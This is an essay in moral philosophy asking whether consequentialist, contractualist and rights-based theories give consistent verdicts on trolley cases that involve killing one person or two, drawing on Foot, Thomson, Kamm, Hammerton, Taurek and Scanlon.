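# Killing one or killing two: whether consequentialist, contractualist and rights-based theories give consistent verdicts

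## What choices and which theories are being compared?

A trolley case is an imagined emergency in which someone can save several people only by causing the death of one. Moral philosophers have used such cases since 1967 to test theories of right and wrong. The name comes from a runaway tram, but Kamm (2024) points out that "the trolley problem" covers every case with the same structure, so it includes the question of whether someone may redirect a flood or an unmanned missile from a large city toward a country town.

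The smallest version of the choice is between one death and two. If the number of lives matters at all, it should matter here, and no one can settle the question by appealing to an impending catastrophe. Consequentialists judge the choice by its outcome, contractualists by what the agent could justify to each person affected, and rights theorists by the claims people hold against being killed. Whether they reach consistent verdicts depends on which choice is meant and what "consistent" means.

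### The standard cases

Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, imagined the driver of a runaway tram who can only steer from one narrow track onto another. Five men are working on one track and one man on the other, and anyone on the track the tram enters will die. Foot compared the driver with a judge facing rioters who will kill five hostages unless the court produces a culprit for a crime. The judge doesn't know who did it, and can save the hostages only by framing an innocent person and having him executed. Most people would tell the driver to steer toward the one man, and most are appalled at the framing, though in both cases one person dies instead of five.

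Foot's explanation relies on a distinction between negative duties, which are duties to refrain from injuring people, and positive duties, which are duties to help them. The driver has a negative duty to the five and to the one, cannot keep both, and so should do the least injury possible. The judge is weighing a negative duty to one person against a positive duty to five, and negative duties are generally stricter. Foot therefore concluded that we can consistently approve of the driver and condemn the judge.

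Thomson (1985), in *The Trolley Problem*, added the cases that most later writers use. In one, a surgeon has five dying patients, of whom two need a lung each, two need a kidney each and one needs a heart. A healthy young man with the right blood type has come in for a check-up. The surgeon asks for his organs and he declines. Everyone Thomson asked said that the surgeon must not cut him up anyway.

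In the case of the bystander at the switch, the driver has fainted, and a passer-by can turn the trolley away from five workmen and onto one. A passer-by who does nothing lets the five die but, unlike a driver who chooses not to turn the trolley, does not kill them. Thomson nonetheless held that the passer-by may turn it, which poses a problem for the thesis that killing one is worse than letting five die. In the footbridge case, the only way to stop the trolley is to push a large man off the bridge so that his weight blocks its path. Everybody Thomson asked said that pushing him would be wrong.

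These reactions came from the people a philosopher happened to ask. *Murderer At The Switch* (Mahon, 2021) recounts how a graduate student, Alex Friedman, examined the proposed solutions to the trolley problem and found that none worked. In 2008 Thomson changed her mind and concluded that the bystander must not turn the trolley. The verdicts on the surgeon and the footbridge have changed less.

These verdicts also concern five lives. The cases can be scaled down to two (one patient needs a heart, the other a pair of lungs), and neither Foot's explanation nor Thomson's depends on the number being five. The number may still matter to other people. Foot allowed that what we would do "when a great many people were involved is another matter". Someone who would kill one person to save a thousand need not do it to save two.

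### Four choices that "one or two" can hide

The phrase "killing one or killing two" fits the driver. People use it loosely for choices of quite different kinds.

| Choice | If the agent does not kill the one | Example, with two in place of five where needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Killing one or killing two | The agent kills two | The tram driver |
| Killing one or letting two die | Two die, and the agent has killed nobody | The bystander, the footbridge, the surgeon |
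| Killing one or letting others kill two | Somebody else kills two | The judge and the rioters |
| Killing one now or killing two later | The agent will turn out to have killed two | A surgeon who has poisoned two patients |

Foot's example of letting others kill involves a mad murderer, known to keep his promises, who will kill two people unless you kill one innocent citizen. If only the number of deaths mattered, anyone wicked enough could make murder your duty by threatening something worse. Foot replied that the duty not to injure people is stricter than the duty to prevent others from injuring them, so you may refuse. Unlike in the surgeon's ordinary choice, the two deaths here depend on another person's decision after you refuse, and a theory may or may not give weight to that.

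In Thomson's case of the poisoned patients, the surgeon's patients need organs because he earlier gave them a harmful chemical, either through carelessness or to inherit from them. If they die, he will have killed them. Judged only by the number of killings, his choice is like the tram driver's, with one on one side and several on the other. Yet Thomson thought it plain that he still must not operate on the young man.

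Thomson considered a narrower principle that would permit the driver's choice but not the poisoner's. It says that one should prefer the option that kills fewer people when both options are things one would be doing to people here and now. Both of the driver's options meet this condition, but the poisoner has already acted, and one of his options is just to fail to undo what he did. Thomson accepted the principle, then asked why it should matter so much whether the act is in the present. The same question arises about future acts, as when a person knows that he will kill two people tomorrow unless he kills one today.

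Many non-consequentialists would also tell that person to refuse. In philosophy, a *constraint* is a moral rule that forbids an act even when the act would prevent more acts of the same kind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Deontological Ethics* (2007) lists constraints among the features of the most familiar forms of deontology, the family of theories on which some acts are wrong however good their results. On those theories, each agent must obey the rule rather than try to minimize the total number of breaches.

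### Three theories and one surgeon

The case of the surgeon with a healthy visitor and two dying patients is convenient for testing each theory, because nobody caused the patients' illness.

**Consequentialism** is the view that the rightness of an act depends only on its consequences. In its simplest form, act consequentialism, an act is right if and only if its outcome is at least as good as that of any other act available to the agent. If the surgeon operates, one person dies instead of two, so he must operate, provided the outcomes don't differ in any other way. In a real hospital they would, because news of the killing would get out and frighten patients away, but the imagined case excludes such effects by stipulation.

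Utilitarianism, which ranks outcomes by total well-being, is the best-known version of consequentialism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentialism* breaks the classic form into eleven claims, most of which one can accept or reject independently. One is agent-neutrality, the claim that outcomes rank the same whether the person judging is the agent or an onlooker. An agent-neutral aim, such as "that fewer people die", is the same for everyone, while an agent-relative aim, such as "that I do not kill", refers to the agent. Philosophers disagree about whether a theory that ranks outcomes in an agent-relative way counts as consequentialist.

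The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* also defines act consequentialism broadly enough that a different way of ranking outcomes yields a different version of the theory. Some consequentialists therefore choose a ranking that agrees with ordinary opinion about the surgeon. According to *The Rejection of Consequentializing* (Muñoz 2020), they reply that killing is worse than letting die, so an outcome that contains a killing isn't the best one. Muñoz thinks this reply gives up what made consequentialism attractive in the first place.

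**Contractualism**, in T. M. Scanlon's 1998 version, bases wrongness on what people can justify to one another. An act is wrong if any principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. To test a principle, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, you ask what each person could say against it on his own behalf. You then compare that complaint, one person at a time, with the complaints other individuals would have against the alternatives. A reasonable person withdraws a complaint if someone else's is larger. People may not combine their complaints, so many people's small complaints cannot outweigh one person's large one.

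One principle would allow surgeons to kill a healthy visitor whenever his organs would save two patients. The visitor can object that he would lose his life. Each patient can make the same objection to a principle forbidding the operation. Each patient's objection is as strong as the visitor's, and the patients may not combine theirs, so the size of the losses does not decide between the two principles.

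Comparing people's losses does not rule out the surgeon's operation, but Scanlon's theory has room for another objection. A person's reasons for rejecting a principle can include the way it imposes harm on him, as well as the harm itself. Scanlon suggests asking which principles licensing others to take our lives people could reasonably reject, and proposes that the acceptable ones may include the view that the value of saving others does not justify killing someone. On that view, the surgeon may not operate. But the view is a substantial moral premise about killing that comparing losses would not have produced, and a consequentialist would want to know where it came from.

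**Rights-based theory** starts from claims that each person holds against others. If an act would infringe such a claim, a better outcome is not enough to justify it. Thomson borrows Ronald Dworkin's card-game metaphor that rights "trump" utilities. The young man has a claim that the surgeon not kill him, and he has refused to waive it. The patients have no matching claim because, as Mahon argues, a surgeon who lets them die infringes nobody's right. On this theory, then, the surgeon must not kill the young man.

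In Thomson's theory, killing someone can be permissible even though he has a right not to be killed. In 1985 Thomson was inclined to think that the bystander who turns the trolley infringes a right of the workman on the other track and wrongs him, but may still turn it. On such a view, infringing a right can be permissible, though not merely because more people survive. A main task for such a theory is to explain what does justify the infringement, and why it lets people turn trolleys but not push anyone off a bridge.

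A consequentialist can also take a halfway position, counting violations of rights as bad outcomes and aiming to minimize them. This view is sometimes called the "utilitarianism of rights". In the surgeon case, it gives the same verdict as a rights-based theory. The patients are dying of organ failure, which violates nobody's rights, so operating would add one violation and prevent none. In the case of Foot's mad murderer, however, it implies that you should kill, since one violation is fewer than two. A theorist who refuses to kill in both cases accepts a constraint, and must then explain how concern for a right can forbid the act that would minimize violations of it.

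### Kant and the label "anti-Kantian"

Immanuel Kant's formula of humanity, published in 1785, requires each of us to use humanity, in ourselves and in everyone else, "always at the same time as an end, never merely as a means". Writers on trolley cases usually take from it a ban on killing as a means, that is, killing someone because his death or his presence is what saves the others. This ban seems to separate the cases clearly. The surgeon needs the young man's body and the person on the footbridge needs the large man's weight, but the bystander could save the others even if the side track were empty.

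Kantians disagree about these cases. Kleingeld (2020), in *A Kantian Solution to the Trolley Problem*, defends roughly the sorting just given. On Kleingeld's account, you use a person merely as a means when he serves as a means in your own reasoning and you have not made that use conditional on his actual consent. This rules out the push. As Kleingeld notes, it shows only that this particular ban doesn't forbid turning the trolley, not that turning it is permissible. Paul Guyer goes much further, arguing that if humanity is an end, we have a duty to preserve as many instances of it as we can, so throwing the switch is obligatory. Kahn (2024), in *Kantian Trolleyology*, objects that Guyer draws this from students' notes of Kant's lectures and from a passage on the Roman statesman Cato's suicide that can be read another way. More damagingly, Kahn argues that a duty to preserve the greater number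 would also favour pushing the man off the bridge. Mahon reads Kant as forbidding even the switch, because the duty not to kill an innocent person allows no exceptions for helping others. *Kant and the trolley* argues that Kant's test applies to the principle on which a particular agent acts, so it yields no verdict on "throwing the switch" in general until somebody has worked out which principles people in that position would be acting on.

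Guyer considers the bystander's act obligatory, Mahon considers it forbidden, and Kleingeld leaves the question open. Because these readings of Kant differ, a theory's verdicts can't show how far it is from Kant. "Anti-Kantian" can only usefully mean that a theory does not base its verdict on Kant's ban on using people merely as means. All three theories fit that minimal description, but only consequentialism is anti-Kantian in origin, since it has no place for such a ban except as a rule of thumb that usually produces good outcomes.

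Scanlon's contractualism draws on Kant's ethics. Scanlon interprets treating people as ends as treating them according to principles they could not reasonably reject. But he looks for principles that nobody could reasonably reject, whereas Kant's followers look for principles to which everyone would agree. He also departs from Kant in denying that an agent's intentions bear directly on whether an act is permissible.

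Most rights theories also contain Kantian ideas. Kant distinguished price, which can be added up and compared, from dignity, which cannot, and a right that a larger sum of welfare does not outweigh is recognisably related to that distinction. Thomson rejected the "means only" idea as a solution to the trolley problem, partly because the idea itself seemed to need explaining. Thomson suspected that any account of why it is wrong to use a person would have to appeal to rights. That reverses Kant's order of explanation while keeping much of his conclusion.

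### What "consistent" can mean

People who call a moral theory inconsistent may have any of three complaints in mind.

The most familiar charge of inconsistency against a theory is that it fails to treat like cases alike. If a theory permits the driver to kill one person but forbids the judge to do so, its defenders must identify a morally relevant difference between the two cases and give that difference the same relevance wherever else it occurs. Foot distinguished two kinds of duty in an attempt to supply such a difference, and Thomson used the bystander case to try to show that the attempt had failed. The difference must also be more than a restatement of the verdict. Thomson makes this point about rights. If someone's only evidence that the workman on the side track has no right against the bystander is that the bystander may turn the trolley, they cannot then use the absence of that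 right to explain why the bystander may turn it.

This demand for consistency is weaker than it looks, because each theory has its own standard for which cases are alike. A consequentialist who ranks outcomes by the number of dead thinks that the driver and the surgeon face the same problem and that it is arbitrary to answer them differently. A rights theorist sees two different problems. Neither has shown that the other is inconsistent, and an appeal to consistency won't resolve their disagreement about what matters.

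A more formal complaint is that a theory's verdicts do not form a ranking. Suppose that, comparing options two at a time, you ought to choose B over A, C over B, and A over C. Each verdict may look sensible by itself, but when all three options are available, whichever you choose, you ought to have chosen another. Philosophers call this a *deontic cycle*. A related failure is that a theory might approve every step in a series of choices that is certain to end, say, with Ann and Ben both dead, when another available course would have ended with Ann dead, Ben alive and everything else the same, so that Ben's death benefits nobody. A theory can fail in either way even if it treats like cases alike by its own standard of likeness.

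The remaining sense of consistency is whether the theories give the same verdict on the same case. This is independent of the other two senses. A consequentialist who counts the dead has an orderly ranking but disagrees with nearly everyone about the surgeon, and two theories could agree about every case while their rankings contain the same cycle.

Agreement on the well-known cases is also weak evidence of agreement on the rest. Foot compared the two kinds of duty with an older Catholic principle, the doctrine of double effect, which sometimes permits causing a harm as a foreseen side effect even though it would be wrong to intend that harm. The two approaches agree about the driver, the judge and the killing of a man for his organs. Foot then described a hospital that could save five patients by making a gas, but doing so would release lethal fumes into the room of a sixth patient who cannot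 be moved. The ban on intended killing does not apply, because his death would be of no use to anyone, but Foot still thought that making the gas would be wrong.

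## If every option is a killing, must the agent kill one rather than two?

Suppose that the tram driver can only steer, and that there are two men on the track ahead and one on the side track. He must kill either one person or two. Foot argued that the driver's negative duties conflict, so he should do the least injury. A consequentialist reaches the same answer by counting deaths, and most people accept it. It is less clear how someone who believes in a constraint on killing can accept it, because the driver who steers toward the one man still kills him.

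Foot's explanation assumes that a driver who fails to steer kills the men ahead. Kamm (2013), in *Who Turned the Trolley?*, sets out the objection that he started the trolley earlier and is now only letting it run, along with Thomson's 2008 answer. Thomson imagined a car driver whose brakes fail with five people in the road ahead. He can steer right and kill one person, or steer left and kill himself. If he takes his hands off the wheel and runs the five down, he cannot plausibly insist that he merely let them die. Thomson thought the same of the tram driver. Kamm adds that the driver, who will otherwise kill more people, might have a duty to turn the trolley, while a bystander might only be free to turn it.

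### Four rules against killing

The usual definitions of a constraint do not cover the driver. For example, Portmore (2021), in *Consequentializing Constraints*, mentions only violations that would stop two or more *other* people from each doing the same kind of thing. His definition covers Foot's mad murderer but leaves open what you should do when all the killings would be your own.

Hammerton (2020), in *Deontic Constraints are Maximizing Rules*, argues that at least four different rules could lie behind a constraint. All four forbid you to kill one person in order to stop others from killing two. Hammerton states them for promises, but the argument is meant to apply to any constraint. For killing, the rules are:

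1. Do not kill.
2. Do not kill when you are able to avoid it.
3. Minimize your own killings overall.
4. At each moment, minimize your killings at that moment.

Two cases show how the rules differ. In Hammerton's original versions, Sylvia has made comparable promises to Asha, Beth and César and cannot keep all three. In SYNCHRONIC, all the promises are due now, and she must break either the one to César or the two to Asha and Beth. In DIACHRONIC, the promise to César is due now and the other two are due next week. If she keeps her promise to César, she will break the other two later.

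The tram driver's choice is a version of SYNCHRONIC, since he must kill either one person now or two people now. A killing version of DIACHRONIC is harder to construct, because people can normally avoid killing anyone later. Suppose, though, that a trolley without brakes is approaching a siding. If the driver turns into the siding, the trolley will kill one man and then stop. If he stays on the main line, in an hour he will reach a fork with two people on each branch and will have to steer into one pair or the other.

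| Rule | SYNCHRONIC: one now or two now | DIACHRONIC: one now or two later |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Do not kill | Both options are wrong | Both options are wrong |
| Do not kill when you are able to avoid it | No verdict | No verdict |
| Minimize your own killings overall | Kill the one | Kill the one |
| Minimize your killings at this moment | Kill the one | Spare the one now and kill two later |

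The entries for the rule about ability depend on what "able" means. The driver is able to spare either the one man or the two, but not all three. If being able to avoid each killing separately is enough, the rule forbids both options and adds nothing to "do not kill". Hammerton therefore takes "able" to mean able to avoid all the killings together. The driver lacks that ability, so the rule does not apply to him.

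Someone might also object to the top right entry because a driver who passes the siding is not killing anyone yet, and so seems to be obeying "do not kill" for now. Hammerton replies that anyone who reads the rule this way also needs a rule against making it the case that you will kill later, and the two rules together again forbid both options.

Making the rule less strict does not help either. Many philosophers hold a moderate view, on which you may kill if that is the only way to prevent a sufficiently enormous harm. They still have to choose among moderate versions of the same four rules, and a difference of one life is presumably too small to reach the threshold.

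### Rules that give no advice

Hammerton objects that the driver gets no help in deciding from either "do not kill" or a version of that rule that applies only to people who can avoid killing. Under the first rule, he is in a strong moral dilemma, where he acts wrongly whatever he does and neither of his duties overrides the other. Under the second, nothing he does at the junction is right or wrong.

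Some philosophers accept that morality occasionally provides no guidance, and Hammerton does not argue against them. Their best examples are of two sorts. In *Sophie's Choice*, a concentration camp guard orders a mother to pick which of her two children he will have killed, and threatens to kill both if she refuses. She has no moral reason to favour either child. Sartre's student must choose between looking after his widowed mother and joining the French Résistance, and it may be impossible to weigh these against each other. The driver's choice differs from both examples because one option kills one more person than the other, and the same kind of thing is at stake on each track.

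The lack of advice looks worse if the driver has a third option, killing all three men. Surely he must not take it. Yet "do not kill" forbids this option only in the way it forbids the other two, and under the rule about ability it isn't even wrong. A defender could reply, correctly, that killing three people breaks the rule three times and killing one breaks it once. But a bare prohibition does not rank the ways of breaking it, so anyone who says that fewer breaches are better has added a second rule.

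Foot's instruction to do the least injury is roughly a minimizing rule. Hammerton examines several ways to combine such a rule with a prohibition and rejects them all. If the minimizing rule takes priority whenever it conflicts with "do not kill", the prohibition never changes a verdict, so Hammerton concludes that it is redundant. The rule about ability is also redundant, because wherever it gives a verdict the minimizing rule gives the same one.

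The remaining possibility is to treat the minimizing rule as a *contrary-to-duty obligation*, an instruction for people who are going to violate a duty anyway. The driver must not kill, but given that he will, he must kill as few people as he can. Here the prohibition does affect the verdict, because the driver who kills the one man acts wrongly by one rule and rightly by the other. Hammerton objects that logicians disagree about whether such obligations are coherent, and that combining this one with the prohibition seems to put the driver's wrongdoing at the wrong time. If he is to blame for the brakes, perhaps because he skipped an inspection, he acted wrongly when he skipped it. At the junction he is doing the best he can. Hammerton thinks that saying he acted wrongly on both occasions counts a single mistake twice.

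The complaint about redundancy seems weaker than the others. Two theories can agree on every verdict and still explain them differently. On Foot's account, the driver has a duty to each man, and the numbers matter only because he can't fulfil all his duties. On the minimizing rule alone, the man on the side track matters as one unit in the driver's total. Hammerton says the prohibition explains nothing that the minimizing rule doesn't, but a rights theorist would presumably reply that the prohibition must come first, and that minimizing applies when you can't comply with it.

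Some supplementary rules do not minimize killings, such as having the driver toss a coin or hold a lottery. Hammerton objects that this conflicts with the common-sense belief in saving the greater number, and that common sense was the main reason to accept constraints. The argument goes back to a trilemma in Hammerton's *Agent-Relativity and the Foundations of Moral Theory* (2017). Believers in constraints either end up with a form of consequentialism in which each agent has his own aims, or can't advise people like the driver, or have to deny that numbers count.

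### Can the right choice be wrong?

Johnson (2019), in *The Intrapersonal Paradox of Deontology*, tries to resolve this problem. As Hammerton reports her view, she keeps "do not kill" as the constraint and agrees that the driver acts wrongly whatever he does, but thinks he ought to kill the one man because the balance of moral reasons supports it. She denies that such support makes an act morally right, as most people assume it does, and admits that this denial is counterintuitive.

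She gives two reasons for this. First, if there are constraints, then acting wrongly should consist in violating one, and in the driver's case the balance of reasons favours a violation. Second, we use the word "wrong" to mark when guilt is appropriate. Someone who breaks one promise to keep two has still wronged the person he let down and ought to feel guilty, even if he made the best choice available.

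Hammerton answers the point about constraints by returning to the minimizing rules. If the constraint requires you to minimize killings, you comply with it by killing one person rather than two, so there is no need to separate what is right from what you ought to do. He answers the point about guilt with an example. Suppose you tell a friend that you will have to break a promise next week because you failed to do what was needed to keep it. You apologize and offer to make up for it, and your friend forgives you. When you then break the promise, further guilt seems out of place. Hammerton infers that the guilt belonged to the earlier failure.

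The example works less well for killing, as Hammerton partly concedes. He describes a person who programs a drone to hunt someone down and launches it days before it finds its victim, and says the wrong plausibly occurs at the launch. That may be right, but it is hard to imagine the parties settling the matter before the drone finds its victim.

A driver whose brakes failed through no fault of his own is a better test. On Hammerton's approach, the driver did nothing wrong, since he made no earlier mistake and chose correctly at the junction. Johnson has to say that the driver acted wrongly. Neither description seems quite right, because most of us would not blame this driver but would expect him to feel that he owed something to the dead man's family. Thomson's idea that someone can permissibly infringe a right fits this better. On this view, the driver wronged the man he killed but acted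 permissibly. If this makes sense, the guilt Johnson points to is not evidence that the act was wrong.

### The bomber who changes his mind

The minimizing rules give the driver the answer nearly everyone wants, but they may do less well in what philosophers call the guilty agent case. A man has planted a bomb that will kill two people. He regrets it, and he can stop the bomb only by killing a third person. Johnson discusses a version in which someone can prevent herself from killing five people by killing one. Constraints address each agent separately, which explains why she may not kill to stop *other* people from killing. But Johnson points out that this does not settle what she should do about her own killings.

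If the bomber must minimize his own killings over his whole life, he has to kill the third person, because he will then have killed one person rather than two. If he must minimize his killings at this moment, he has to refuse, since refusing involves no killing now. The bare prohibition also forbids him to kill the third person. Whether it forbids refusing too depends on whether he is still in the course of killing the two.

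Hammerton's remark about the drone does not help the rule about overall killings. The bomber may have done wrong when he planted the bomb, which would leave killing the third person as the only new wrong he could commit. But the rule counts killings, and he has not killed anybody until the bomb goes off. One could rewrite the rule to count acts such as planting bombs, whether or not anyone dies. Then it would give the bomber no reason to defuse the bomb, even when doing so would burden nobody, and the reason would have to come from a separate duty of rescue.

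Thomson's surgeon, who poisoned his own patients and still must not operate, is in much the same position as the bomber. Kamm's description of the case suggests how someone could tell the driver to kill as few people as possible and still tell the bomber not to kill. When he chooses, the surgeon can either kill one person or let his patients die, whereas the driver will kill somebody by what he does at the junction, whichever way he goes.

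This distinction is useful but can't be the whole explanation, and Kamm has cases that challenge it in both directions. Suppose the driver falls off the trolley and lands beside a switch. He can turn the trolley onto one person or let it run into five, so at this moment he is choosing between killing and letting die, just like the surgeon. Kamm thinks he may turn it. A principle that permits killing to avoid becoming the killer of more people would explain this, but it would also allow the surgeon to operate, and Kamm doesn't think he may.

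Suppose a driver can stop his trolley only by pressing a button that topples a fat man from a bridge onto the track. He kills five people if he takes his hands off the controls and one if he presses the button. Both options are killings in the present, but Kamm still finds it impermissible to topple the man. She says the same about a driver who could stop the trolley by setting off a bomb, if a piece of the bomb would kill a bystander as a side effect.

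If Kamm is right about the button, both minimizing rules fail even when every option is a killing. The same cases weaken Hammerton's argument against supplementary rules. Hammerton notes that SYNCHRONIC does not involve using anyone merely as a means, but the candidate supplements all minimize regardless of how people die. A rule that required the driver to kill fewer people only in certain ways would be a different supplement, and not a redundant one. The answer for the bomber may also depend on the details. Stopping the bomb with someone's body seems much like toppling the man. If he could only roll the bomb away from two people and toward one, he would be more like the driver beside the switch.

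### Whose killings, and when

The bomber case also makes it harder to say what a constraint is for. If its point is to give each of us a special concern with what we ourselves do, then the bomber should want to have killed one person rather than two, and should kill the third person.

A case in *Agent-Relative Restrictions and Agent-Relative Value* (Emet 2010) suggests that the concern to minimize your own killings goes wrong even when saving the others doesn't require killing anyone. You have deliberately injured a patient, who will die unless you help. Somebody else has deliberately caused similar injuries to two other patients, and you can't help them if you help yours. If you must minimize your own killings, you should save your victim and let the other two die. Emet allows that your patient may have a special claim on you, but thinks it self-centred to regard this outcome as more deserving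 of favour.

Johnson's solution is to make constraints relative to the time as well as to the agent. She rejects the view that people may violate a constraint to reduce their own total of violations. According to her summary in Ohio State University's *Christa Johnson defends dissertation* (2018), you may not infringe a constraint now just to prevent an infringement in the future. She would still permit an infringement to save a million people, for example. The bomber has only two people to save, so he must leave the third person alone.

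On one view, the constraint comes from the person the agent would kill, not from any special importance of the present moment. Bruns (2021), in *The Paradox of Deontology*, develops Kamm's idea that people are inviolable, meaning that others may not kill them even to prevent more killings. On this view, the third person has the same protection whether the bomb is the agent's own or a stranger's. The bomber has strong reason to save the two people he endangered, but no permissible way to do so.

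Numbers can also matter on this approach. Bruns allows that a bystander who can stop only one of two killers should stop the one who would kill more people. But the driver has inviolable people on both tracks, so he cannot decide where to steer from their status alone. He still needs something like Foot's instruction to do the least injury. Someone who believes in inviolability can therefore tell the driver to kill one rather than two and tell the bomber not to kill, but only by using two principles.

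Steuwer's *Constraints, you, and your victims* (2023) takes a position between these, basing the constraint on the relation between the agent and his potential victims. The bomber is a difficult case because he has potential victims on both sides. Such a theory has to explain why his relation to the person he would attack now matters more than his relation to the two people beside his bomb.

Protecting the third person by appeal to time has an unwelcome result, shown in the bottom right entry of the table. A driver who may not kill now to prevent his own later killings has to pass the siding, spare the one man, and kill two people at the fork an hour later. Hammerton points out that the rule about the present moment needs a supplement anyway, because it would clearly be wrong not to prevent yourself from breaking a promise tomorrow if nothing else were at stake. But a supplement strong enough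 to require the driver to turn into the siding may also require the bomber to kill.

It is also unclear what counts as later. A tram driver might reach the one man in five seconds and the two in ten, and nobody thinks the extra five seconds give him a reason to run down the two. A defender can answer that a killing happens when the agent acts, not when the victim dies, so a driver who steers toward two people an hour away is already killing them. The driver who passes the siding is different because he still has to steer at the fork. The distinction is clear, but it makes a great deal depend on whether the driver has to steer again, even though two people will die whichever way he steers.

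## Can contractualism prefer two lives to one without adding them up?

Foot's instruction to do the least injury assumes that killing two people is a greater injury than killing one. A consequentialist can defend that assumption by adding up the losses. Scanlon's contractualism doesn't allow adding them up, so it needs another argument for the same conclusion. Philosophers have mostly looked for one in rescue cases, where nobody kills anyone and the only question is whom to save.

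*What Is Wrong With Kamm and Scanlon's Arguments Against Taurek* (Doggett 2009) describes the smallest case of this kind. Alan, Bob and Christine will all die unless you give them medicine. Alan needs the whole supply, while Bob and Christine need half each. Each would lose thirty-odd years of good life. You have no special tie to any of them, and helping would require almost no sacrifice from you.

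### One objection at a time

Contractualists compare objections singly because of what philosophers call the separateness of persons. Steuwer (2020), in *One-by-One*, introduces the idea with a parent whose child has a painful disability. Moving to the city would give the child access to treatment but take away friends and the comfort of the countryside. The parent may move if the treatment would do the child more good than the move would do harm. But suppose the move would help one child and burden a sibling. Because the benefit and the burden now fall on different children, comparing the totals doesn't seem to settle whether the parent may move.

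Utilitarians know that a family isn't one big person but, as Steuwer notes, they can still ask why the same method of weighing shouldn't apply to both. Contractualists answer that a principle has to be justifiable to each person who must live with it. That is why Scanlon doesn't let many small complaints outweigh one large one.

The same rule causes trouble when everyone stands to lose the same thing. Alan's objection to a principle of saving the greater number is as strong as Bob's or Christine's objection to a principle that lets you save Alan instead. If you may only compare people one at a time, you can't weigh Bob's and Christine's objections together against Alan's.

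### Taurek's coin

Taurek (1977), in *Should the Numbers Count?*, argues that nobody has a duty to save five people rather than one just because there are more of them. In his example, a drug can save either one man, David, or five strangers who need a fifth of the dose each. Suppose David owns the drug. If you told him that five deaths would be worse than his, he could ask, "Worse for whom?" It would be worse for each of the five, but not for him. Taurek thinks David wrongs nobody by keeping his drug. He then argues that if David may favour himself, anyone else who owns the drug and has no special obligation to the five may also favour David.

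Taurek also appeals to friendship. Many people think you may save a friend rather than five strangers. Yet if you had promised the drug to the five, liking someone else better would not release you from the promise. A duty to save the larger group must be weak if a mere preference can override it, and Taurek concludes that no such duty exists.

The step from David's permission to everyone else's is doubtful. People may have a special permission to protect their own lives, which a stranger does not acquire by siding with them. Taurek applies his principle even when the losses are unequal. He thinks that if B may keep his arm rather than save C's life, a third party may also save B's arm and let C die. A contractualist should reject this, because C's objection is plainly stronger than B's. So someone can refuse to add up losses without accepting Taurek's argument about David.

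When he has no special concern for anyone involved, Taurek would toss a coin to decide whom to save, even if the choice were between one person and fifty. This gives each person an equal chance. But if five equally valuable objects were in one burning room and a sixth in another, he would rescue the five, because their value to him adds up. People matter to him because of what each of them stands to lose, and no person's loss is greater because others die too.

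Taurek says only what he would do. Doggett reads him as holding that you have to save somebody but may choose either group, so you don't have to toss a coin.

### What each procedure costs

A weighted lottery, like a coin toss, gives Alan a chance. Each person gets one ticket, and you save the winner along with anyone you can save at the same time. Alan wins one time in three. Otherwise Bob or Christine wins and both survive.

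| Procedure | Alan's chance of survival | Bob's and Christine's chance | Expected deaths |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Save the two | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Weighted lottery | 1/3 | 2/3 | 4/3 |
| Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | 3/2 |

The expected number of deaths is the average if the same choice came up many times. With the coin, two people die half the time and one dies the other half, so the average is ½ × 2 + ½ × 1 = 3/2. With the lottery, it is ⅓ × 2 + ⅔ × 1 = 4/3.

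The gap in expected deaths between the two procedures widens as the larger group grows. For one person against *n*, the coin leads to (*n* + 1)/2 expected deaths and the lottery to 2*n*/(*n* + 1), which is always below two. In Taurek's case of one against fifty, the coin leads to 25.5 expected deaths and the lottery to about 1.96. The lottery is therefore far easier to defend when the numbers are lopsided, although it gives the lone person in Taurek's case only a 1 in 51 chance of being saved.

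Bradley traces the coin toss to a principle called Equal Greatest Chance, under which each person should get the greatest chance of survival that everyone else can also have. The word "greatest" rules out letting all three die, which would also treat them equally.

Switching from lives to chances doesn't break the tie. If you replace the coin with the lottery, Alan's chance falls by a sixth, Bob's rises by a sixth and so does Christine's. If you then replace the lottery with simply saving the two, Alan loses another third and each of the others gains a third. At each step Alan's loss is exactly as large as Bob's gain. Someone who prefers the coin must hold that equal chances matter in themselves, and someone who prefers saving the two must explain why Christine's gain counts on top of Bob's. (Whether contractualists should be judging principles by people's chances at all is a separate dispute.)

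### Scanlon's tie-breaker

In Scanlon's explanation, if only Alan needs the medicine, you must save him. If Bob needs it too and you can't save both, Bob's claim balances Alan's and you may save either. If Christine also needs it, and you can save either Alan or both Bob and Christine, a principle that still let you save either side would make her presence irrelevant to your decision. Scanlon thinks she could reasonably reject that principle because her life has the same moral importance as the others', so her claim must at least break the tie.

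Christine complains on her own behalf that the principle gives her claim no weight, not that she and Bob together have more to lose than Alan. Scanlon grants that a weighted lottery does give her claim weight, because her ticket improves the odds that she and Bob are saved. But her dying is a reason to save her, not merely to improve her odds. Once you have given Alan's claim its full weight, Scanlon sees no reason to "reshuffle the moral deck" by holding a lottery.

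Otsuka (2000), in *Scanlon and the claims of the many versus the one*, objected that Scanlon's argument does combine claims. Brooks (2002), in *Saving the Greatest Number*, quotes Otsuka's main point that Christine's claim tips the balance only "in combination with" Bob's. Her claim alone would tie with Alan's. If Otsuka is right, the argument relies on the claim of a group, which Scanlon wanted to exclude.

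Brooks also reports Rahul Kumar's reply that Bob has no pooled claim and is simply lucky to be in the same boat as Christine. This doesn't seem to help, because Christine is equally lucky to be with Bob, and whichever of them you treat as the tie-breaker, you need the other to make the tie. Brooks agrees with Otsuka about combining claims, but thinks contractualism still differs from consequentialism in how it reaches its verdicts and in the weight it gives to a rescuer's own safety. Those differences may be enough to distinguish the two theories, but agreeing with Otsuka means giving up the view that contractualists never combine claims.

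Doggett argues that Christine has no complaint in the first place. Suppose you may save either side. Before Christine arrived, you could save Alan or Bob. Now you may save her as well, and you must if you save Bob, so her presence has changed whom you may save. Doggett compares her with Diane, who joins Bob and Christine and can share their medicine. The rule of saving the greater number already required you to choose their side, so Diane doesn't affect which side you choose either, yet nobody thinks the rule ignores her.

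Doggett then asks what "balancing" claims means. It might be a procedure that rescuers go through, but a rescuer who already knows there are two people on one side and one on the other doesn't need it. It might mean that Alan's claim and Bob's cancel out, leaving only Christine's. But then Christine's arrival would remove your reason to save Bob, which is very odd. On the most natural reading, your reasons to save Bob and Christine add up to something stronger than your reason to save Alan.

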